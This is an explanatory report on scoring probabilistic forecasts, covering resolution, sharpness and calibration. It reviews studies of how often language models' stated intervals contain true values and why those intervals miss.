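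We also need a reference forecast to calculate resolution. If the true answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 across questions, a 90% interval based on that distribution alone would score 82.5. Resolution is then about 41 for the original model and 62 for each successor.

### Sharpness is not resolution

Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while resolution also depends on what happens. Suppose Model C gives forecasts of 90% and 10%, like Model B, but the events it puts at 90% happen 60% of the time and those it puts at 10% happen 40% of the time, as with Model A. Model C is as sharp as Model B, but its resolution is only 0.01. Its reliability term rises to 0.09 and its Brier score to 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

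"Sharpness" can mean something different in older papers. In 1963 the meteorologist Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into two terms and used "sharpness" for the part that remains after removing miscalibration. That part equals uncertainty minus resolution, so it depends on the outcomes. The word has usually meant a property of the forecasts alone only since the 2007 paper by Gneiting and colleagues.

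A forecaster can also have high resolution and make terrible predictions. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extends the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. A "sign-reversed" forecaster knows μ, the state of the atmosphere, but always centres the forecast on −μ. A noisily informed forecaster sees μ with an added error of variance 0.5 but treats the observed value as exact. When Pohle scores the central estimates by squared error, uncertainty is 2 for every forecaster, so their scores differ only because of miscalibration and resolution.

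| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Resolution | Miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run average | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Informed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign-reversed | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Noisily informed | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The sign-reversed forecaster has the same resolution as the informed one, because anyone who knew about the mistake could recover all the information by reversing the sign. Isotonic methods would not count this resolution, since they do not allow recalibration to reverse the order of the forecasts. The noisily informed forecaster is more realistic. Recalibration would move each of this forecaster's estimates a third of the way back towards the long-run average and reduce the mean squared error to 1.33. If the added error had a variance above 1, a forecaster who could not recalibrate would do better to ignore the information.

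### The sharpness principle

The advice to maximise sharpness subject to calibration rests on a conjecture that Gneiting and colleagues called the sharpness principle. They proposed, "deliberately loosely", that following this advice is equivalent to seeking the ideal forecast. In a weaker version of the conjecture, any sufficiently calibrated forecaster states at least as much uncertainty as the ideal one. If this were false, an overconfident forecaster could pass the calibration check and look better than the ideal one.

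The difficult part was establishing how much calibration is sufficient. Pal claimed in 2009 to have proved that a flat PIT histogram is enough when variance is the measure of uncertainty, but the proof was wrong. Pal (2010) gave a counterexample in *Amendments and Corrections*, and Machete (2012) reproduces it in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*.

The counterexample uses exponential distributions, which often describe waiting times. Half the time, the outcome is the longer of two independent waits, each with a mean of 1, but the forecaster states the distribution of a single such wait. The other half of the time, the outcome is a single wait with a mean of 0.25, but the forecaster states an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. Outcomes tend to be higher than forecast in the first case and lower in the second, and the two errors cancel exactly in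 the PIT histogram. The stated variance averages 0.625 and the true variance averages 0.656, so a forecaster with a flat histogram can be too confident on average.

The principle does hold under auto-calibration, which means calibration within every group of identical forecasts. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, gives a short proof for proper scores in general. CRPS makes the idea easy to see, because another way to write it is

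CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and E denotes an average. If the forecaster is auto-calibrated, the outcome y behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. On average the first term then equals E|X − X′|, and the expected score is ½ E|X − X′|. This depends only on how spread out the forecast is. For auto-calibrated forecasters, then, a better score and a sharper forecast are the same thing. A proper score is best on average for the ideal forecaster, so no auto-calibrated forecaster can be sharper. For a bell curve the expected score is 0.56 times the standard deviation, which gives 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological one, close to the 0.56 and 0.78 in the simulation.

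Tsyplakov warns that perfect auto-calibration may be impossible in practice. Language models are often far from it, as Qin and Andriushchenko's test showed when GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had low coverage. For such models, the proof doesn't justify preferring narrower ranges.

Pohle therefore proposes replacing sharpness with resolution. Under the "calibration-resolution principle", the most accurate forecaster has the best combination of low miscalibration and high resolution. This follows from Murphy's decomposition, since forecasters cannot change the uncertainty term. The principle applies to both point and distributional forecasts, whether or not the forecaster is calibrated. If forecasts are auto-calibrated, maximising resolution is equivalent to maximising sharpness, so the sharpness principle is a special case.

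In economic forecasts, miscalibration and resolution can change quite differently. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in average forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. These forecasts were much worse for the next quarter than for the current one because they had less resolution. In the Bank of England's forecasts, resolution fell towards zero at longer horizons, often while miscalibration rose.

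Sharpness is still easier to measure than resolution, which requires an estimate of how outcomes vary with the forecasts. Sharpness alone can also reveal problems. Machete found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts for a year or more ahead were all less sharp than the long-run distribution of inflation. The Bank was stating more uncertainty than someone who looked only at past inflation rates would have.

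### What can mislead

Murphy's formulas assume that forecasters use a limited set of probabilities. A language model may answer 72% to one question and 73% to the next, so evaluators usually group similar probabilities into bins. Errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 60% on some questions and 90% on equally many others, and 75% of each group come true. In a bin from 50% to 100%, the average forecast and the frequency are both 75%, so reliability appears to be zero when it is actually 0.15² = 0.0225.

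When forecasts are grouped into bins, the three parts may also not add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that two more terms are needed, one for how much the forecasts vary within each bin and one for how closely they follow the outcomes there. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the usual three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the Brier score.

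Many narrow bins create the opposite problem, because each contains few questions. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% on 20 questions, the share that comes true will usually differ from 70%. The expected squared gap is 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105, so chance alone produces a reliability term as large as Model A's. With 100 questions, the expected gap falls to 0.0021. Chance also inflates resolution. With one question per bin, every frequency is 0% or 100%, so even a model that guesses at random appears to have perfect resolution.

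Resolution also depends on the reference forecast. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear trend. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run distribution, but only 0.043 relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer. A language model may likewise seem well informed about inflation when compared with a long-run average, but much less so when compared with last year's figure.

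The uncertainty term can make Brier scores misleading when models answer different questions. If only one event in ten happens, a model that always answers 10% has a Brier score of 0.09. That is better than Model B's 0.17, even though the model that always answers 10% has zero resolution.

A model can be sharp without being informative. If it answers 90% or 10% at random and half the events in each group happen, it is as sharp as Model B, but its resolution is zero and its Brier score is 0.41. Measures of sharpness can also disagree. A forecast that inflation will be close to either 1% or 5% has a wide 90% interval and a large variance, though it rules out most values in between. Machete prefers entropy, which measures how concentrated the probability is wherever it lies, while Syrjänen recommends measuring concentration and spread together.

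## Do more capable models' intervals contain the truth more often?

More capable models' intervals usually contain the truth more often, but the gain varies from less than one percentage point to more than 30, and even the best models often fall well short of nominal coverage. The gains are largest when researchers give the same questions to small and large models. These gains seem to come mostly from better estimates, since the large models make much smaller errors while their intervals are about as wide as the small models'. Coverage barely changes in other comparisons, including one between two generations of OpenAI's models and one in which a model received more information about the same questions.

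### Coverage depends heavily on the test

Three studies from 2026 report how often recent models' intervals contain the truth. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* tested eleven models' 95% intervals for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The correct answers were calculated from raw data on personality, health and jobs, so that a model could not just recall a published figure. Between 9% and 44% of a model's intervals contained the correct answer, depending on the model and how much it reasoned before answering.

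Qin and Andriushchenko drew 1,000 questions from news articles and asked models for 90% intervals. One question was by how many million ounces silver demand would exceed supply in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 older articles. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to 79.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures correspond to width-to-error ratios of about 0.53 and 0.76 under the coverage formula. Not every question required a forecast. One published example was how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, which they settled at a UN summit in November 2024.

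The third study, Koyun's *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), gave three models the registered plans of 655 clinical trials and asked how much the treatment would change the share of patients with a particular outcome. If 30% of treated patients and 20% of the control group recover, the answer is 0.10. Across 878 such comparisons, the models' 90% intervals contained the correct answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5, 58% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (a smaller model, also from Anthropic) and 59% for Llama 3.1 70B (an older open-weight model from Meta).

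Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in two of these studies. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 9.5% of the time on the population statistics, almost 50 percentage points below the coverage of its 90% intervals on the clinical trials. No two models differed that much within any of the three tests. We therefore can't learn much about capability by comparing coverage across tests, and need to compare models on the same questions.

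The wording of the request matters too. Qin and Andriushchenko told models to act as calibrated forecasters and to use wide intervals if their searches found nothing relevant. When the request did not mention 90%, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. (Strictly speaking, a range with no stated probability has no nominal level to miss.)

### Larger models: smaller errors, similar ranges

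The biggest gain from one model to another was within Anthropic's Claude family. On the population statistics, coverage was 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42.6% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.5. The difference was smaller in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, with 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 14.8% on the smaller side of the comparison. (The paper does not specify whether this figure belongs to GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano or both. Companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the researchers inferred them from each company's product range.)

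We can estimate how much of each gain came from better estimates by applying the coverage formula to the studies' published figures, though these calculations do not appear in the studies. For a 95% interval, Haiku's coverage of 9.5% implies a width-to-error ratio of 0.06, and Opus's coverage of 42.6% implies a ratio of 0.29, which is 4.7 times as high. Averaged over three levels of reasoning effort, Haiku's median error was 91% of the true value and Opus's was 23%, so Opus's errors were smaller by a factor of 3.9. If Opus had kept Haiku's range widths, its smaller errors alone would have raised coverage to about 36%. Ranges about 20% wider would account for the remaining 6 or 7 points.

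The table repeats the calculation for the other comparisons. The last column shows the formula's prediction if the stronger model made smaller errors but kept the weaker model's range widths.

| Comparison | Weaker model's coverage | Stronger model's coverage | Reduction in errors | Predicted coverage if only errors changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5, population statistics | 9.5% | 42.6% | 75% | 36% |
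| Smaller GPT-5 models to GPT-5.2, population statistics | 14.8% | 20.0% | 30% to 41% | 21% to 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 5, clinical trials | 58% | 70% | 19% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B to Sonnet 5, clinical trials | 59% | 70% | 15% | 67% |

In all four rows, better estimates could explain most or all of the gain in coverage. GPT-5.2's coverage was slightly lower than expected from its smaller errors, which suggests its ranges were 5% to 20% narrower than those of the smaller models. In the clinical trials, Sonnet 5's ranges would need to be only 5% to 7% wider than those of the other two models to explain the rest of its gain.

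These results suggest that coverage rises with model size, because the errors shrank proportionally more than the ranges did. But they don't show that larger models judge their own uncertainty better, since smaller errors inside ranges of unchanged width would produce much the same pattern.

The estimates are rough, especially for the population statistics. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, but on questions from a US health survey the models' median guess was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. The published widths can't be used to check the estimates, because *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* shows them only in a chart, as a proportion of each model's own answer. If a model guesses too low, its ranges look wider than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, had a median error of 80% to 89%, while the older GPT-4.1 had one of 39%. This gap is surprising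 if the errors reflect only what the models know, and confusion over units or formats might explain some of it.

Some of the clinical trial results may have been in Sonnet 5's training data, since none of the trials fell entirely after its knowledge cutoff. If the model had memorized results, its errors would be smaller than for a new trial, and its coverage probably higher.

Even so, its intervals were too narrow. Trial results vary by chance because each trial has a limited number of patients. Given the average sampling variance that Koyun reports, even someone who knew every treatment's true effect would need a 90% interval about 0.23 wide. The language models' intervals also averaged 0.23, so they left almost no room for uncertainty about whether the treatment works.

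### Newer models: higher coverage, with an exception

In Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting test, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had higher coverage than their predecessors. The researchers conclude that improvements in general capability at least partly improve calibration. But smaller errors alone could produce this trend, as they could for the larger models.

The exception is the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, where coverage rose by only 0.7 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each model's coverage is about 1.4 points, so this rise could easily be chance. The newer model also had the worse interval score, so this is not a case of errors and ranges shrinking together.

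Qin and Andriushchenko infer from the scores that GPT-5.1 concentrated its ranges around plausible outcomes instead of widening them to allow for uncertainty. They may be right, but the score also depends on how far the truth fell outside the ranges that missed it. They calculate the score on a logarithmic scale, so a range whose top is twice its bottom adds 0.69, while a miss by a factor of two adds 13.9. If width alone had produced GPT-5.4's average score of 7.32, the top of a typical range would have been more than a thousand times the bottom. Misses must account for much of that score, so GPT-5.1 may have had narrower ranges, smaller misses or both.

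The same applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 68.0% coverage and a relatively poor score. The researchers conclude that its intervals were wide but still missed many outcomes. A few very large misses could also explain the score.

More recent models are still overconfident. GPT-6 Astra is apparently the newest model with published interval results. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 46% of the time in *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal data analysis with at most a few dozen interval questions per run.

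### More information about the same question

Any two models differ in many ways at once. Koyun offers a cleaner comparison because each model predicted every trial result twice. One prompt named and described the treatments, and the other withheld them but kept the disease, the outcome measure and the rest of the plan. The experiment was meant to test whether the models used any knowledge of the drug, but it also shows how coverage changes when the same model is given more information.

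When Sonnet 5 was not told the treatments, it removed 46% of the squared error of a simple baseline that predicts the average effect for every trial. When it was told the treatments, it removed 57%, so its typical error was about 11% smaller. Coverage barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The coverage formula implies that the ranges became about 9% narrower, almost matching the reduction in error. Of the comparisons here, this one fits flat coverage best, because Sonnet 5's predictions improved while it remained just as overconfident.

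The extra information helped the other two models less, making their errors only about 4% smaller. Haiku's coverage fell from 59% to 58% and Llama's from 63% to 59%, so both models may have narrowed their ranges slightly too much.

Koyun also tested prompts that included descriptions of the patient groups from the posted results. With these prompts, naming the treatments did raise Sonnet 5's coverage, from 70% to 74% for the same kind of outcome and from 67% to 77% for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure. But some of the descriptions contained words such as "responded" or "remission", which can give away part of the result, so these versions are weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it learns something useful about an uncertain question.

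Searching for information had mixed effects. Qin and Andriushchenko found that background text generally improved both coverage and interval scores, and that access to a news archive helped further, especially for open-weight models. But in the published figures, two of the stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, did slightly better without the archive. GPT-5.1's coverage was 76% to 78% with background text alone and 74.6% with the archive.

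In a small experiment with 25 questions from each dataset, the Zagreb researchers found that web search made estimates worse overall, raising the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. They suggest that search results can interfere with a model's existing knowledge.

### More reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. More reasoning should reduce overconfidence if models are overconfident because they answer too quickly, for example without considering how an estimate might be wrong.

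*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found that higher reasoning effort led to wider ranges across its nine reasoning models, but did not significantly change coverage or accuracy. The models may have widened their ranges on questions where their estimates were too far off for this to help, or coverage may have risen too little to detect. At GPT-5.2's coverage of 20%, for example, ranges 10% wider would add only 2 percentage points if the errors stayed the same. The models also declined to answer different questions at different effort levels, which makes the comparison less exact.

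Accuracy did improve for one model, GPT-5.2, whose median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium effort, then barely changed at high effort.

Qin and Andriushchenko found a clearer benefit in some models when they supplied background text but no search tool. The table shows coverage at the 90% level, with the interval score in brackets (lower is better).

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
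| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% (7.43) | 78.4% (6.97) | 76.0% (7.42) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% (7.45) | 69.7% (7.05) | 72.6% (6.74) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% (8.35) | 71.4% (8.12) | 72.7% (7.80) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% (8.62) | not available | 65.0% (8.29) |

Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose 7 points and its interval score improved by about 10%. GPT-5.1 did not improve overall. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that extra reasoning makes strong models narrow their ranges without improving coverage. GPT-5.1 gives this little support, since its score was practically the same at high effort as at low effort.

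The two studies may disagree because they asked different kinds of questions. The background text in a news question can give a model last year's figure and reasons why this year's might be different. A model has much less to reason from when it doesn't know how common a health condition is in a particular group. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked about population statistics too, some from the same health survey, and also found that reasoning effort made no consequential difference. They tested this on only one reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

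### Better scores for whole distributions

Renda and colleagues asked six models for full probability distributions instead of intervals. The 178 questions covered health, jobs and company finance. One was about the average funding of non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. They compared each model with a simple statistical forecast based on five records chosen at random from the relevant group, such as five patients or five job advertisements.

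The table shows each model's CRPS divided by that of the five-record forecast. A ratio below 1 means the model did better than that forecast.

| Model | Health | Jobs | Company finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.17 | 10.56 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.76 | 4.56 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 3.31 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.65 | 2.50 | 1.04 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 1.17 | 2.42 | 1.01 |

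Larger models and reasoning models generally scored better, although the differences almost disappear for company finance if we leave out the smallest model, Llama 3 8B. It misunderstood the units in many questions, so its scores are a poor measure of how it handles uncertainty.

Renda and colleagues present these scores as evidence about calibration. But CRPS also rewards better central estimates, so the table can't show whether calibration or the central estimates improved. They found no significant difference in point error between most of the models, so the better-scoring ones may have stated more suitable spreads. Settling this would require splitting CRPS into its components.

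The study also found that every model tended to guess too high. More than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of each model's forecast distributions, where a calibrated model would have exactly a quarter. On company finance, a range had to extend about three standard deviations either side of even the best models' central estimates to contain 80% of the true values. For a calibrated bell curve, 1.28 would be enough. The models were also overconfident on health questions but underconfident on jobs. By contrast, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* reports overconfidence in every domain, including on questions from the same jobs website, Glassdoor. Models may therefore express different amounts of uncertainty when asked for a distribution than when asked for an interval.

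### Do ranges widen when errors are larger?

A model whose intervals contain the truth too rarely on average may still give wider intervals for its less reliable answers. If so, users can learn from the widths which answers to trust less, although they still can't take the stated probability literally.

In the clinical trials, Sonnet 5's predictions tended to be more accurate when their ranges were narrower. When Koyun ranked the predictions by the width of their ranges, the average error was 0.039 in the quarter with the narrowest ranges, compared with 0.098 across all predictions. From the other published figures, we can calculate that it was about 0.15 in the quarter with the widest ranges. Some of this may be easy to achieve, because when an outcome is rare in both groups, the difference between them can't be large, and a narrow range around zero is a safe answer.

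Qin and Andriushchenko report a similar tendency for all eleven of their models, though its strength varies considerably. They divided both the error and the width of the range by the true value to make small and large quantities comparable, but this can make error and width appear related when they are not. Suppose a model answers every question with the range from 50 to 150. If the truth is 20, the midpoint is off by four times the true value and the range is five times as wide as the true value. If the truth is 100, the error is zero and the width equals the true value. The larger relative error comes with the larger relative width, even though the model never changed its range. Dividing by the model's own central estimate, or using logarithms as they do for the interval score, would avoid this problem.

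Their results by size of answer suggest that the adjustment is far from enough. Most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but for answers above 100,000 most were below 65% and several were below 50%. Grouping questions by the true answer exaggerates the decline somewhat, as it does for days of extreme weather. But the groups span several orders of magnitude, so the effect should mainly be on answers close to a boundary and probably can't explain a drop of 15 points or more.

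Renda and colleagues found that the link between stated uncertainty and actual error depended more on the subject than on the model. When models stated more uncertainty on a health question, they tended to have larger errors, but the link was unreliable for jobs and company finance. More capable models were not consistently better at identifying which of their own estimates were poor.

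## When an interval misses, is the estimate wrong or the range too narrow?

Coverage treats all misses alike, whether the true value lies just outside the interval or far away. If a model predicts inflation of 3%, with a range from 2% to 4%, and the actual figure is 4.2%, a slightly wider range would have been enough. If the actual figure is 15%, the model needed a better estimate. Two studies examined which problem causes misses, one with models that analyse data and one with models that answer from general knowledge. Both mainly attribute the misses to narrow ranges, but poor estimates probably explain more of them than either study suggests.

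### A test with known answers

*CausalDS* uses invented data, so it can measure exactly how far off each interval was. A program sets up a network of causes and effects and generates a table of data from it, and a language model writes a matching story. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The model being tested reads the story, analyses the table with its own code, and gives an estimate and a 95% interval for one of the effects. Sometimes the correct answer is to decline. For instance, the model can't determine irrigation's average effect on erosion, because soil type influences both and is not in the data.

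The benchmark also varies measurement quality. In the clean version, the table gives the story's recorded variables directly. In the others, it gives several noisy readings in place of some important variables, and only a small part of the table also includes their true values.

Twelve models each took two exams three times. The first exam has 100 tasks whose mix resembles published research, and the second has 200 harder tasks, most with heavy measurement noise. The models produced 2,231 usable intervals for causal effects, and 39% contained the true effect (56% on the first exam and 37% on the second). For 95% intervals, coverage of 39% implies that they were about 26% as wide as they needed to be. Coverage was 79% with clean data and 29% with the noisiest data.

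### Centred and shifted misses

*CausalDS* groups the 1,358 misses by whether the model's estimate was acceptable, meaning its relative error was at most 0.25. The widths in the table are divided by one plus the size of the true effect. The last row shows how much wider an interval with the same centre would have to be to reach the true value.

| | Centred but too narrow | Shifted estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
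| Number of misses | 984 | 371 |
| Share of all misses | 72.5% | 27.3% |
| Median width | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| Median widening needed | 2.7-fold | 7.1-fold |

(In the other three misses, the estimate was acceptable but the interval was not centred on it.)

The paper concludes that the typical miss combines a correct estimate with too much confidence. Noise makes shifted estimates more common. All 15 misses on clean data were centred, but 39% of misses under the worst noise were shifted. Models widened their ranges as the noise increased. Between the two noisiest levels, the median width rose from 0.048 to 0.098 for intervals that missed and from 0.062 to 0.165 for those that hit. But the ranges were still far too narrow at the worst level, where coverage was 29%.

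If a model's stated uncertainty were right and its errors followed a bell curve, an error large enough to require widening the interval 2.7-fold would occur about once in eight million questions.

### How close is "centred"?

The definition of an acceptable estimate is generous. The median centred miss is 0.054 wide, so it extends 0.027 on either side of its midpoint. The allowance of 0.25 is about nine times that distance.

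The cutoff for an acceptable estimate is even more generous for small effects, because the benchmark divides each error by one plus the size of the true effect. In one task, the true effect was −0.121. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". *CausalDS* gives the relative error as about 0.09 and treats the estimate as acceptable, although it understated the size of the effect by 86%. Any estimate between −0.40 and 0.16 would pass in this task, including some with the wrong sign. The case was not unusual, since the interval's relative width equals the median for centred misses. The interval would have had to be 3.4 times as wide to include the true effect.

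(The paper may not apply the rule consistently. It describes the misses on another task as shifted, including one with an estimate of 0.20 for a true effect of 0.42. That estimate would be acceptable under the same calculation, but not if the error were a percentage of the true effect.)

A stricter definition, with a limit of 0.05, would probably make shifted estimates the majority. Multiplying the median half-width by the median widening gives a relative error of about 0.07 for a typical centred miss. This is a rough guide, but it suggests that the stricter limit would reclassify more than half of the centred misses.

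Any such limit is partly arbitrary, because every centred interval that misses has an error larger than its half-width. The source of the error is more informative. In the task with the true effect of −0.121, all eight leading models missed in all three runs, with nearly the same estimate. Measurement noise had weakened the apparent link between two variables (attenuation), which pulled the estimates towards zero. Wider intervals would have improved coverage, but the underlying fault was in the estimates.

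The problem was different in the task with a true effect of 0.42, where Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs because it adjusted for a confounding variable differently each time. The best adjustment could not be determined from the data, so a good interval would have allowed for uncertainty about the method as well as random variation in the data.

The models' code suggests that their intervals often leave out the possibility that the estimation method is wrong. When the leading models' effect estimates were materially wrong, 95% of their scripts calculated the interval with a standard formula, by repeatedly resampling the data, or both. These techniques usually measure how much an estimate would vary between samples if the method were right. Successful attempts used them about as often, so the choice of technique does not explain why some intervals missed.

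Models can do much better on intervals for individual rows of data than on intervals for causal effects. In a small experiment with ten matched tasks, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 gave 90% intervals for individual rows, and these had 88% to 90% coverage at every noise level tested. Yet none of its 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true effect when the data were clean. One likely reason is that a model can test its row-level intervals on rows it already has, but can't check its causal intervals this way because the true effect isn't in the table.

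### Good decisions with weak intervals

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, passing 96% on the first exam and 90% on the harder one, and was also best at recognising when to decline. But it came only fourth overall on the harder exam, because its intervals were weaker than its estimates. Across both exams, its effect intervals had 46% coverage. The standard error is around 6 percentage points, because each run has only about 62 questions that ask for these intervals and repeating them adds little independent evidence.

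Interval coverage was only loosely related to overall performance. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest pass rate on the first exam, but it and Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model from Google, had the lowest coverage. In their centred misses, the intervals needed to be six to eight times as wide. The open-weight GLM 5.3 had the highest coverage, and its intervals in centred misses needed to be 1.8 times as wide. Its lead may partly reflect which questions it answered, since it gave valid intervals for about 53 of the 59 interval questions on the harder exam, while GPT-6 Astra answered all 59.

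Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra suggests that newer models' ranges can improve along with their estimates. On the harder exam's estimate-only questions, GPT-6 Astra's average error was 23% smaller than GPT-5.5's. If the ranges had stayed the same width, an improvement of that size would leave ranges that were six times too narrow still about 4.6 times too narrow, but *CausalDS* describes GPT-6 Astra's intervals as only somewhat too tight. Its ranges were therefore probably wider relative to its errors. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.5 skipped about a fifth of the estimate-only questions.

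GPT-6 Astra also made a few very large misses. Before the benchmark capped extreme scores, its average interval score on the harder exam was 41.8, compared with 1.6 for GLM 5.3. If we count only its best run on each question, its average falls to 1.5. A few very bad intervals can dominate such an average even when most are only moderately too narrow.

### Ranges that do not widen on request

When models answer from general knowledge instead of data, a simple test is to request a higher confidence level and see whether their ranges widen. Epstein and colleagues did this with FermiEval, a set of 500 rough-estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school science competition. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion).

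The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model from xAI, all inexpensive releases from 2024 and 2025. The share of their intervals that contained the true value was far too low, and it stayed roughly constant as the requested confidence level rose from 90% to 99.8%. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, along with three comparisons.

| Nominal level | Coverage of stated intervals | Expected if ranges widened like a bell curve | Expected if the model considers a 65% slice | Coverage of intervals from token probabilities |
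| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 71% | 62% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 84% | 64% | 90% |

The bell-curve column assumes that the width-to-error ratio stays at about 0.55, the value implied by the result at the 90% level. Under that assumption, coverage should rise by 21 percentage points between the 90% and 99% levels. It rose by only one, so the ranges were not simply too narrow by a constant factor.

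### The truncation hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge implies a full distribution of possible answers, but that the model uses only a continuous slice of it each time it answers. They call this a "perception tunnel". The slice starts at a random point and contains a share β of the total probability. The model treats this slice as if it were the whole distribution.

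Suppose β is 65% and the slice runs from the 20th to the 85th percentile of the full distribution. To give a 90% interval, the model cuts 5% of the slice from each end, which leaves an interval from about the 23rd to the 82nd percentile. This interval contains only 58.5% of the full distribution. In general, if the nominal level is 1 − α, the interval contains

β × (1 − α)

of the full distribution. If that distribution is itself calibrated, this is also the expected coverage. As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage levels off at β, so a slice of about 65% fits GPT-4o-mini's results reasonably well.

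The last column of the table provides some support. For these intervals, the researchers asked the model for a single whole number, the power of ten, and looked at the probabilities it gave to different first tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time). They collected the most likely powers of ten until the total probability reached the requested level. These intervals had much better coverage than the ranges the model stated, so the model's probabilities contain uncertainty that its stated ranges leave out.

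Even so, the 99% intervals contained the true value only 90% of the time, which means the wider distribution is also overconfident. The interval score improved from 238 to 191 at this level but worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 at the 90% level. The methods also differed in more than how the model's uncertainty was read, since the original prompt allowed brief reasoning before the answer, while the token method took the first token of a number-only reply.

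### What would count against it?

The clearest test would be to ask the same question many times. If each interval came from a random 65% slice of the full distribution, the lower end of a 90% interval should move between about the 3rd and 38th percentiles of that distribution. If it barely moved, the random-slice idea would be wrong.

Repeated answers should also make it possible to recover the missing tails. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the 5th percentile of many lower ends converges to the 5th percentile of the full distribution. In the example, the lower ends are spread evenly from 3.25% to 38.25%, so their 5th percentile is 3.25 + 1.75 = 5%. The same method works for the upper ends, and it doesn't require knowing β. If ranges built this way still had coverage near 65%, either the slices would not be random or the full distribution would also be too narrow.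 The paper reports no such experiment, and the researchers dropped a related method because it needed too many samples.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected repeated answers to the same 500 questions from 15 open-weight models, but they asked for estimates instead of intervals. For the median model, 89% of the variation in errors came from error shared by all of the model's answers to the same question. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by only 1%.

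This result is compatible with the idea that models draw on a different slice each time, if each slice covers 65% of the distribution. A model that answers with the middle of such a slice from a bell curve should give estimates that vary little, and about 94% of the variation in errors should be shared. Very small slices would be hard to reconcile with the result, because each answer would be almost a random draw from the full distribution and the shared part would fall to about half. The models and settings differ from those in FermiEval, so this is only indirect evidence.

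The question format could explain part of the flat coverage. The prompt required both ends of the interval to be whole powers of ten, so a slightly wider range would often round back to the same bounds. The answer key also records only powers of ten, so, as Fortuna and Bertalanič point out, a correct estimate can appear almost ten times too high. This could turn some accurate but very narrow ranges into misses.

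But rounding cannot explain most of the misses, because many were huge. At the 99% level, each power of ten outside the interval adds 200 to the score. GPT-4o-mini's average score of 238 therefore implies that its misses fell outside the interval by about three powers of ten on average, or a factor of a thousand, unless its ranges were implausibly wide. A few extreme questions may have raised this average, but large errors were also common in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, where 17% to 54% of individual answers, depending on the model, were off by more than a factor of 100. On questions like these, better estimates would help at least as much as moderately wider ranges.

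Newer models seem to respond more to the requested level. The three that Qin and Andriushchenko tested widened their ranges somewhat as the level rose, but the gap between the requested level and actual coverage still grew. Truncation would make the gap grow in this way. By contrast, if errors followed a bell curve and ranges were always 0.7 times the correct width, the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points at the 80% level to 12 at the 95% level. But errors with heavy tails could also make the gap grow, so this pattern alone cannot confirm truncation.

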